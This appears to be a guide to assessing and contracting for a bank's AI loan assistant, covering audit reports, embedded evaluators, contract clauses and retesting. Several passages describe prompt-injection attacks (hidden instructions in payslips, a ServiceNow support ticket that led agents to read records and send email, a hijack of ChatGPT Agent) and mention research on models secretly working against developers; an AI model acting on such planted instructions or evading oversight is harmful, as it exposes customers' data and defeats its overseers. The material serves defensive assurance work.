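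The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more relevant to the bank because it has a control for prompt injection. But when the Alliance launched its assessment programme, STAR for AI, in October 2025, a vendor could reach the first level by publishing its own answers to a questionnaire. The second level also required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an automated check of those answers. Neither level required an outsider to test the matrix's controls one by one, so if a vendor says it was "assessed against the AI Controls Matrix", the bank should ask who tested the control for prompt injection, and how.

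### Reading one report

Suppose the application supplier sends the bank a SOC 2 Type II report in December 2026. The bank's security officer finds the following:

| Part of the report | What the officer finds | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A "document-processing platform", with no mention of the lookup tool | Asks whether the auditor examined the tool |
| Period | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Asks what has changed since June |
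| Opinion | Unqualified | Reads the exceptions anyway |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 former employees still had working accounts | Asks whether those accounts could open the bank's data |
| Excluded suppliers | The host and the model developer | Asks for separate evidence about each |
| Client's controls | The client limits which records the tool's account can open | Checks that the bank does this |

An "unqualified" opinion is the good result. It means the auditor concluded that the controls met the criteria in all important respects, though individual controls may still have failed. In this report, 8% of the sampled accounts stayed open, so if 150 people left the supplier during the year, about 12 may have kept their access. The report usually includes the supplier's explanation of an exception, but the auditor generally hasn't tested it.

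A sample with no exceptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If engineers skipped the required approval for 5% of code changes, an auditor who checked 25 changes at random would have a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁵).

Auditors often use the "carve-out" method, which leaves the vendor's own suppliers out of the audit. They check that the vendor monitors its suppliers but don't examine the suppliers themselves. For the loan assistant, this leaves out both the developer and the host. The host probably has its own SOC 2 report, which the officer can read in the same way. For the developer, the officer also needs the attack results in the system card.

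Clients can easily overlook the list of controls left to them because it appears in a report about the supplier. Auditors call these "complementary user entity controls" and base their conclusion on the assumption that the client has them in place. If the bank lets the tool's account open every customer's file, the auditor's clean opinion on the supplier doesn't apply to the bank's set-up. The officer should copy each control into the bank's responsibility matrix and name the person responsible for it.

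The supplier may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since June. It writes this letter itself, without an auditor. If the supplier switched to a new model in September, the officer should ask for new test results.

### Assessors inside the AI developers

These audits do little to examine how a developer trains its models or how the models behave. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let specialist evaluators work inside their companies to study this.

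Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reason for using a third party, which is that evaluators can see information the company can't safely publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

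Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom. Those on its lowest tier study one limited subject and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

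OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Their work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
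| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months.

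Critics object most to the limits on conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave so many of these decisions to the company.

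The assessors can at least report how they were limited. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

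Restrictions on conversation probably do more damage than redactions. Readers can see a redaction and trust the report less, but they can't tell when a restriction has kept an engineer from giving an informal warning.

### What a client can use

The bank wants to know about attackers, while most of these assessors study whether the model itself is dangerous. The two subjects partly overlap. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. No client could have obtained this evidence about the developer's security on its own.

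Transluce's review could also help the bank indirectly. If Transluce finds that OpenAI tests alignment carelessly, clients have reason to doubt the other tests in OpenAI's system cards. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but this matters little to the bank, which can buy only released models.

None of the announced projects covers the host's machines, the application supplier's code or instructions hidden in a client's documents. The bank therefore can't use a favourable report from any of these assessors to fill in the matrix rows on doctored payslips.

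Outside experts can test finished products too. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker, but they then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent through its inputs. The full attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on any website where the user was logged in.

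A conventional penetration tester might have dismissed the software flaws, and a tester who studied only the model would probably have missed them. The bank should look for an assessor who can test both software and models.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Vendors usually choose and pay the firms that audit them, so an auditor that reports too many problems risks losing the vendor's business to a more lenient competitor.

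Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy for this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. The 240 factories in the control group still chose and paid their own auditors.

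For the other 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories responded by polluting less, and average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary between factories).

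The trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also doesn't show that SOC 2 auditors invent results on anything like this scale. An international accounting firm has a reputation with thousands of other clients to protect. But Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval to work, so accreditation alone doesn't guarantee honesty.

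The repeat measurements apply best to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and compare a new reading with the old one, and an assessor can rerun 50 of a supplier's 1,000 doctored payslips. A judgement that a company "manages its risks appropriately" is much harder to repeat. Random checks would therefore work better for attack tests than for management certificates, provided the supplier keeps the test documents and the version of the system that was tested.

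Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs many assessors who can do the same job. Many firms can audit a software supplier's accounts and code changes, but few can examine the training of a leading AI model. For application suppliers, a group of banks that runs joint assessments could choose the assessor, and the vendors could pay into a common fund.

An assessor that refuses a vendor's money can still depend on the vendor in other ways. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't yet agreed the details. Transluce therefore needs OpenAI's goodwill, much as a paid auditor needs a client to renew its contract. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI has paid earlier assessors in money or subsidised computing and never tied payment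 to the results. Paying regardless of the results removes the most direct incentive to favour OpenAI, but assessors may still want to be invited back.

An assessor's right to publish can matter as much as pay. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The final terms gave assessors more freedom than the reported demands would have, possibly because the dispute had become public.

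### Public and private assessors

Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine audit regimes in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They found that the best division between public and private auditors depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims.

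Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight can do black-box tests and audits of security and governance, which other industries already buy from private firms. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public staff for its share of the work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

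Under this division, a private auditor can examine the application supplier. It is less clear who should search for backdoors. The search is a security audit, which suggests a private firm, but it requires the developer's training records, which are among the most sensitive information in the industry. The case is stronger for a public body, or a private one that the government vets, because every client of the model needs the same answer and none can verify it.

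Another proposal would grade audits of leading AI developers on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, assessors audit a system for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if someone tries to deceive them. This scale would help clients because "independently assessed" can currently describe anything from a two-day visit to months inside the company.

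The grade would measure how thorough the audit was, though, and a thorough audit may find a badly protected system. The bank would therefore still need to read the assessor's findings. Suppliers would be tempted to advertise the developer's grade as if it rated security or their own product.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Auditors mostly check whether a vendor has suitable controls and follows them, while an attacker looks for whatever the controls missed, as Cathedral did when it got into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents carried out the intrusion.

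Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers who report flaws in its systems under published rules. Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed, so they sent the agents in through its vendors' software. According to TechRadar, the agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information on salaries and job offers.

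Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how to judge this, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It also warned the companies whose software had the flaws and has not named them publicly.

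Anthropic adds that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and there was no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to influence how the break-in is described. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and would prefer the incident to seem small. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, and he thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic manages its software vendors. His view seems fair, since the direct attacks failed and the attack through vendors succeeded within 12 hours.

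An audit could easily have missed the gap. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, but that standard doesn't require a certifier to attack the software a company uses for sales. A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that staff review each vendor every year without trying to break in through one.

Darin Fredde of Ridge Security argued that the real test of the repair is independent verification that those routes are closed. A retest by somebody else would be better evidence than the vendors' own confirmation, and a client whose contact details were in the systems could reasonably ask for one.

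The dispute over the rules is harder for an outsider to settle. A company's bug bounty gives researchers permission to attack that company, but it doesn't clearly cover other companies' software, which may hold other clients' data. Requiring permission from every company involved would protect those clients, but would also let the vendor with the weakest security refuse the test it most needs.

An assessor hired to attack the bank's supplier could face the same problem on the first day. Before the work starts, the bank, the supplier and the assessor should agree which companies' systems are included and when the assessor must stop after gaining access. The assessor should also record every action and hand over the complete log, which would prevent a later argument about what the assessor had disclosed.

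## Writing the duties into the contract

The bank's responsibility matrix isn't binding until its rows are written into a contract. The bank has only one contract, with its application supplier, so that contract must also cover the host's and the developer's work. The supplier can safely promise only what it does itself or what the other two have promised it.

Those upstream promises usually come from standard terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, dates Anthropic's commercial terms to June 2025. Those terms apply to firms that buy Claude directly from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, firms that use Claude through another platform are covered by that platform's terms. The loan assistant's supplier rents its model through a host, so it should read the host's terms first. Anthropic's usage policy applies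 in both cases.

The table below compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's 2025 services agreement and Amazon Web Services' May 2024 customer agreement. It also uses the companies' addenda on personal data, including Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and OpenAI's addendum (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon Web Services |
|---|---|---|---|
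| Changes to the service | No set notice period for a changed model | Notice if an update materially reduces functions | 12 months' notice before ending a material function, with exceptions |
| Breach of personal data | Notice within 48 hours | Notice "without undue delay" | Notice without undue delay |
| Audit by the client | Once a year, at the client's expense | Once a year, at the client's expense, or a summary of existing reports | Reports from outside auditors |
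| General limit on what the vendor pays | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, for the service concerned |

OpenAI has since updated its services agreement. ConductAtlas reports that the current version, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the limit of 12 months' fees.

### Disclosure, testing and audits

The bank wants the contract to list the facts it needs, such as model versions, attack test results, and how long each company keeps applicants' text. Vendors resist promising to disclose "all relevant security information" because that has no clear limit and could include trade secrets. The usual compromise is a list of named documents, which the client receives in confidence at signing and again whenever they change. Anthropic already gives clients its audit reports and a summary of its latest penetration test on request. Neither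 would cover doctored payslips, so the bank's list should also include the supplier's own test results.

The bank wants the supplier to permit test attacks on a copy of the assistant and to get permission from the developer and the host. Vendors worry that real attackers will claim to be testers, but they can usually accept tests that run from named accounts on agreed dates and use invented data, if the findings go to the vendor first. The contract should also rule out suspending the service because of a permitted test, since Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.

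The bank would also like to inspect the vendor whenever it chooses. A vendor with 1,000 clients can't host 1,000 inspections, and each inspector might see other clients' data. Most vendors therefore offer an outside auditor's report every year and let clients do their own inspections only after an incident or when a regulator asks for one.

Anthropic's addendum is somewhat more permissive because it allows one audit a year without a special reason. The client must first agree on the scope with Anthropic, and usually pays Anthropic's costs as well as its own. A second audit within 12 months requires signs of a problem or a demand from a data protection authority, so a banking supervisor's request may not be enough.

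These audits cover how a vendor protects data, but they give the client no clear right to examine how a model behaves. Solicitors Journal, advising lawyers who act for financial firms, suggests asking for summaries of the vendor's validation tests and monitoring results, which lets the vendor keep its code and training data private. That is a sensible exchange for a bank, which couldn't do much with the code.

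### Notice of changes

The bank wants to know about a new model before applicants' payslips reach it. Solicitors Journal recommends a minimum notice period, a separate copy of the system for testing, and a right to delay the change if it creates an unacceptable risk. Vendors resist because running old versions costs money and some security fixes can't wait.

Suppose the supplier offers 30 days' notice of a model change and the bank needs 42 days to retest. The new model would handle real applications for 12 days before the bank finished testing it. The bank could ask for 60 days' notice, or accept 30 if it can stay on the old version until its tests are complete. Urgent security fixes need an exception. The supplier could install them immediately, provided it tells the bank the same day and can reverse them.

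Standard terms give clients much less time. Under OpenAI's agreement, a client has five business days after notice of a material reduction in functions to decide whether to leave. A client that needs six weeks to test has to decide long before it has results. The notice goes to the account holder's email address, which in this case is the supplier's, so the supplier should promise to forward it within one business day.

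Amazon's 12-month notice period is more useful, but it covers Amazon's own services and may not cover another company's model in Amazon's catalogue. The supplier should check this before promising the bank how long a particular model will remain available.

### Notice of incidents

Anthropic's 48-hour promise covers breaches of Anthropic's own security that expose personal data. If a doctored payslip makes the assistant reveal another customer's income, nobody has broken into Anthropic, so the promise probably doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover a newly discovered weakness in the model that hasn't yet exposed any data.

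The bank should therefore define an incident more broadly in its own contract. Solicitors Journal suggests including serious failures of the model, wrong AI output that ended up in the supplier's work, and suspected exposure of customer data. Vendors fear having to report every odd answer. A threshold solves most of this problem. For example, the contract could require a report only when an event exposes a customer's data or changes a lending recommendation.

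The deadline matters too, because notice has to pass through several companies. If the developer, the host and the supplier each take 48 hours to warn the next company, the bank finds out after six days. Its own reporting deadlines are shorter:

| Report | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| US federal bank regulators | 36 hours | The bank determines that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred |
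| New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The bank determines that an incident has occurred, including at a vendor |
| EU financial supervisor, first report under DORA | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware | The bank classifies the incident as major |
| EU data protection authority | 72 hours | The bank becomes aware of a breach of personal data |

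A vendor's six-day delay won't usually make the bank miss these deadlines, because the time starts only when the bank learns of the incident or judges how serious it is. The delay mainly harms customers, who could have been watching their accounts during those six days. A supervisor may also ask why the bank accepted such a slow chain of warnings.

The deadlines are harder to meet when the bank notices the problem first. Suppose loan officers see another customer's data in a summary at 9 a.m., and the bank classifies the incident as major at 2 p.m. Under DORA, it must send its first report by 6 p.m. A vendor's duty to give notice within 48 hours does not help in this case. The bank needs the vendor to answer urgent questions within an hour or two, on a phone line that is also staffed at night.

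A reasonable clause would require a first warning within 24 hours, even if the vendor doesn't yet know the cause, followed by regular updates. Vendors worry that an early warning will look like an admission of fault. Anthropic's addendum deals with this by stating that a notice is not an admission of fault or liability, and the bank can safely agree to the same wording.

### Passing the duties to subcontractors

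The bank wants the host and the developer to have the same duties as the supplier. But the supplier may have accepted the host's and developer's standard terms years before it met the bank, and it can't renegotiate them for one client. Instead, it usually agrees to take responsibility for its subcontractors' failures as if they were its own, and to tell the bank before it adds a new subcontractor.

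Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar promise about the companies that process personal data for them, subject to their limits on liability. Anthropic gives clients 15 days to object to a new processor and treats silence as consent. OpenAI gives them 30 days. An objection starts a discussion, but neither company gives clients a veto. If the supplier takes a week to forward Anthropic's notice, the bank has eight days left to investigate the new processor.

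Suppliers can also set extra terms for their clients. BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026) sets additional data protection terms for customers of the software firm BRYTER who use Claude models in its product. The bank should ask its supplier for any such terms before signing, and compare the supplier's promises with those the supplier has received. If the supplier promises 60 days' notice of a new model but gets only 30, it is taking a risk it may not be able to manage.

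### Warranties

A warranty is a promise that gives the client a legal claim if it turns out to be false. The bank would like a warranty that the assistant is secure. Anthropic doesn't offer one, since it provides its services "as is". OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This warranty covers only what the documentation describes, so if OpenAI warns there that a model sometimes follows hidden instructions, it hasn't broken the warranty when the model does so.

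Vendors have good reason to refuse a general promise of security, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never follow instructions in a payslip. But the vendor can promise that its lookup tool will open only the current applicant's file, since ordinary code can enforce that limit.

For the model, the vendor can promise to do certain work, such as testing each new version with 3,000 doctored payslips, reporting the results and keeping its filter switched on. Solicitors Journal also recommends that warranties refer to the product's "intended or foreseeable use", so the contract should state that the assistant reads documents from strangers.

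### Liability caps

The bank pays $240,000 a year for the assistant, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. A plausible breach would cost the bank $3 million. Even if the supplier were entirely to blame, the bank would bear $2.76 million of the loss, or 92%.

The bank could recover even less in the first year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's caps count the fees a client paid in the previous 12 months. If the bank's contract used that wording and the bank paid monthly, the cap after three months would be only $60,000. The bank can avoid this by setting a minimum cap in dollars.

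Contracts also exclude certain kinds of loss. Anthropic's contract excludes indirect losses, such as lost business, even after a security failure. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for indirect losses if OpenAI broke its own security or confidentiality commitments, but the liability cap generally still applies, so claiming for them may not get the client more money.

Clients often ask for unlimited liability for data breaches. Suppose the supplier has 20 lenders as clients, each paying $240,000 a year, and one flaw costs each of them $3 million. The total loss would be $60 million, more than 12 times the supplier's yearly revenue of $4.8 million, so the supplier couldn't pay even if it had agreed to unlimited liability.

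A common compromise is a higher liability cap for security failures. If the cap were five times the yearly fee, the supplier would owe the bank up to $1.2 million, and the bank would have to cover the remaining $1.8 million. But if all 20 lenders had the same clause, the supplier could owe $24 million, five years' revenue. The bank should therefore require the supplier to have insurance, and ask whether the policy's limit applies to each client or to all of them together.

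Solicitors Journal advises financial firms not to accept less protection from a supplier than the supplier has from its own vendors. That minimum is low if the supplier bought its model on terms like Anthropic's. The bank should ask for more, but not for full compensation, which would give it less reason to be careful.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs when a third party makes a claim against it. The bank wants one from the supplier for claims by applicants whose data leaks. But the main indemnities that Anthropic and OpenAI give clients cover claims about intellectual property, such as copyright, not security.

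Clients promise more in return. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer must defend Anthropic against claims related to material the customer or its users submit, and the liability cap doesn't apply to this duty. If the supplier had bought Claude directly and a doctored payslip exposed someone's data, the supplier might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law caused the claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires clients to cover claims related to the applications they build.

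Exclusions can remove much of an indemnity's value. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, exclude test versions of products from its indemnities. They also exclude copyright and similar claims over a model's output if the client ignored the safety features OpenAI provided. The terms make clients responsible for the actions of OpenAI's agent features and for the decisions clients make with its financial services product.

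Alternatively, the bank and its supplier could each cover claims that arise from what they control, up to the higher cap. The supplier would cover flaws in its code and stolen staff accounts, and the bank would cover excessive permissions and careless officers. This works best if the responsibility matrix is part of the contract, because otherwise the two companies will argue about who controlled what after a breach.

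### Exit

When the contract ends, the bank wants its data back, proof that the vendor has deleted its copies, and time to move. Vendors don't want to support a former client indefinitely or hand over prompts they spent years improving. A paid transition period with a fixed list of items usually satisfies both sides. Solicitors Journal suggests that the list include prompts, settings and test data, and that the vendor keep its logs of decisions for a set period afterwards in case a regulator asks about them. The bank should own its doctored payslips and their results, so it can run the same tests on the next product.

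The supplier may also lose access to its model. Anthropic can end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and the bank's retest alone takes 42 days, so the supplier should have a second model that the bank has already tested. A small supplier might also be sold or close. According to Mondaq, this is common among AI companies, and a client may do better to let the contract pass to a buyer under agreed conditions than to forbid any transfer.

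Under Anthropic's data addendum, a client has 30 days after the contract ends to ask for a copy of its data. Anthropic deletes its copies within the same period, except data it needs for purposes such as legal compliance or combating misuse. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a client that committed to a minimum amount of spending and leaves early immediately owes the unpaid part, unless it ended the contract for cause. It is unclear whether leaving because of a reduced service counts as cause.

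### What stronger clients get

Some clients can change standard terms. On 30 April 2026, the US government's purchasing agency approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for government buyers. OpenAI is also a demanding client. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets rules for subcontractors that do professional work for OpenAI or its customers.

| Subject | US government as OpenAI's client | OpenAI as its subcontractors' client |
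|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Changes for the worse | The government must consent to a material reduction in service | Subcontractors must warn OpenAI before weakening their controls |
| New companies with access to data | The client may object within 30 days | OpenAI must approve them in advance |
| Inspection | Once a year at the client's expense, or a summary of reports | On reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends |

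The government also removed its duty to indemnify OpenAI and gained a refund if OpenAI discontinues a prepaid service. But the cap of 12 months' fees stayed, with a few more exceptions, such as fraud. The bank's supplier is unlikely to get the cap raised if a buyer as large as the government couldn't, or didn't think it worth the effort.

OpenAI's position may be fair. Its subcontractors' staff may work inside OpenAI's or its customers' systems, and OpenAI can inspect a few subcontractors more easily than thousands of clients could inspect OpenAI. Still, a client could point out in a negotiation that OpenAI itself requires notice within 24 hours, so it can't easily argue that such a deadline is impossible.

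### When the client has to accept standard terms

Most small clients can't negotiate with a developer or a large host. The bank has a better chance with its application supplier, because $240,000 a year may be a lot of money to that supplier. It can also negotiate alongside other lenders, or ask the supplier for a short side agreement with only a few essential terms.

If the client can't change the terms, it can still change how it uses the product. Mondaq recommends internal rules on use, turning off risky features and, where possible, giving the vendor synthetic data, which resembles real records but describes no real people. Small clients can also watch for changes to the terms. Anthropic, for example, offers email alerts when its business terms change.

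Reducing the loss from a breach may be worth more than any contract clause. Suppose the bank limits what the assistant's account can open, so that a breach costs $600,000 instead of $3 million. That saves $2.4 million, and the bank can do it without anyone else's agreement. Raising the liability cap from one year's fees to five would recover at most another $960,000, and only if the bank could prove that the supplier broke the contract and the supplier could pay.

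Sometimes the client should decline the contract. If the supplier won't name its model, promise any notice of changes or allow a test, the bank would be connecting strangers' documents to its customer records with no way to check the result.

### Clauses that public bodies require or recommend

An EU bank has an advantage when negotiating with a vendor because DORA makes some clauses mandatory. Every contract for technology services must describe the service and where the vendor processes data. It must also provide for the return of data, help during an incident, cooperation with supervisors, and rights to end the contract.

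If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include measurable performance targets and plans for keeping the service running. The vendor must report developments that could materially affect the service and provide a transition period when the contract ends. The bank and its supervisors must have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor, but the bank and vendor can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients.

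One data protection audit a year falls well short of this. A 2025 regulation made under DORA requires the same inspection rights at subcontractors that support such a function. If the bank uses the assistant for most of its loans, its supplier may therefore need a special agreement with the host, and perhaps with the developer. The supplier has to ask the host for this agreement, though a host that serves many banks will probably have one ready.

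In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version covers risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight, cybersecurity and audits. A bank can copy these clauses, but they deliberately leave out liability and payment, so it would still have to negotiate the liability cap.

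The AI Act also lets the AI Office recommend voluntary terms for the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The office doesn't appear to have published any as of early December 2026. Until it does, companies can start from the subjects that *Digital Omnibus on AI* recommends covering in such contracts, including testing, logging, help with incidents, model updates, known failures and audit rights.

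### What a contract cannot shift

A contract can set out who pays, but the bank still answers to its supervisor, even for an incident that the supplier missed. The bank may recover some of its costs from the supplier, up to the contract's liability cap, though some countries don't let a company pass on a fine.

A contract between companies also can't take away an injured person's rights. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive.

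The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a security update that the product needed to stay safe. If an attacker exploits a defect and somebody is hurt, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker.

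Component makers can be liable too. If a defective model makes a finished product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the product's manufacturer. Whichever pays can seek a share from the other, and their contract can affect that share. A product manufacturer can agree in advance not to claim from a small software supplier if its software proves defective.

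The directive will rarely apply to the loan assistant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files, but not purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone. An applicant who loses a loan because of an error, or whose payslip leaks, usually can't use it. The directive matters much more to a hospital that buys AI to help calculate doses.

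An applicant whose payslip was leaked could claim compensation under EU data protection law for both financial loss and distress. If the bank and its supplier were both responsible, the applicant could claim the whole amount from the bank. The bank could then recover the supplier's share, but a badly written liability cap in their contract might limit how much it gets back.

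## Repeating the assessment after changes and incidents

An assessment describes an AI system as it was when it was tested. The developer or the supplier can change the loan assistant afterwards without anyone at the bank noticing, because the software still calls the model by the same name and the loan officers see the same screen.

Vendors also add AI to software that the bank has already approved. SC Media describes vendors that pass a yearly security assessment and then add AI functions months later in a routine update. The client treats the update as an upgrade to a product it has already assessed and doesn't start a new review. The warning comes partly from a co-founder of Panorays, which sells software for monitoring suppliers, but it fits the earlier survey finding that most financial institutions only partly know which of their vendors use AI.

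The bank makes changes too. Suppose it lets the assistant email applicants to ask for missing documents. Before this change, hidden text in a payslip could at worst make the assistant copy another customer's data into a summary that only bank staff read. After it, the same text might make the assistant email that data to the attacker.

### Events that call for a new assessment

| Event | Who usually notices first | What the bank should repeat |
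|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces or alters the model | Developer | Attack tests on the whole assistant |
| The supplier changes its instructions, filter or backup model | Supplier | Attack tests on the whole assistant |
| Another vendor adds an AI feature in an update | That vendor | The vendor's risk ranking, then a review of the data the feature can read |
| The bank adds a tool, a data source or a permission | The bank's own engineers | The permissions review, and attacks that try to use the new access |
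| Officers begin to approve recommendations without reading the documents | Lending department | The test with doctored applications in the officers' work |
| Somebody publishes a new kind of attack | Outside researchers or the developer | A test with that attack |
| A scanner flags a model or software component | The scanning company | A search of the component inventory |
| Attackers break into a supplier | The supplier, or a client that sees odd activity | A review of the data and access keys that the supplier holds |

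The bank is rarely the first to know about a change or incident, so it depends on the notice clauses in its contract. It can also watch for changes that nobody announces. Every morning, a program could submit the same 50 invented applications and compare the recommendations with earlier ones. If several answers change at once, something behind the interface has probably changed. The applications contain no hidden text, so the check shouldn't break the developer's rules on attacks. Microsoft lists unexpected behaviour after an update among the signs of an AI incident, and warns that many organisations don't yet monitor for such signs.

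A vendor may also learn of a risk and leave the product as it is. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test in which Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put instructions for AI agents into a support ticket on the business platform ServiceNow. The agent that read the ticket got other agents to help carry out the instructions, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Each client then had to decide whether to keep using the feature, but a client whose purchasing department left the email unread might not have known there was a decision to make.

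The bank can't repeat the whole assessment after every change. A new button colour needs no test, and a new permission may need only a day's work on that permission. A new model needs the full set of attacks. For agents that act without approval of each plan, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a quarterly review of how independently each one works. This would catch a gradual change that never looked important enough to trigger a review.

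### Comparing the old model with the new one

Suppose the supplier wants to replace the assistant's model. The bank tests both versions with the same filter, settings and kinds of doctored payslip. The old model fails 2 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 9 of 1,000.

The new model's failure rate is four and a half times as high, but there were only 11 failures in total, 9 from the new model and 2 from the old. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each failure would be about equally likely to come from either one, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 6.5% of the time. That is the p-value from a two-sided exact test, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

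This doesn't show that the versions are equally safe. At 95% confidence, the results fit anything from a new model that is slightly safer to one that is about 40 times as vulnerable. The bank needs more data. If the same rates hold over 2,000 tests of each version, the old model will fail 4 and the new one 18, and the p-value will fall to about 0.004, which would be strong evidence that the new model is worse.

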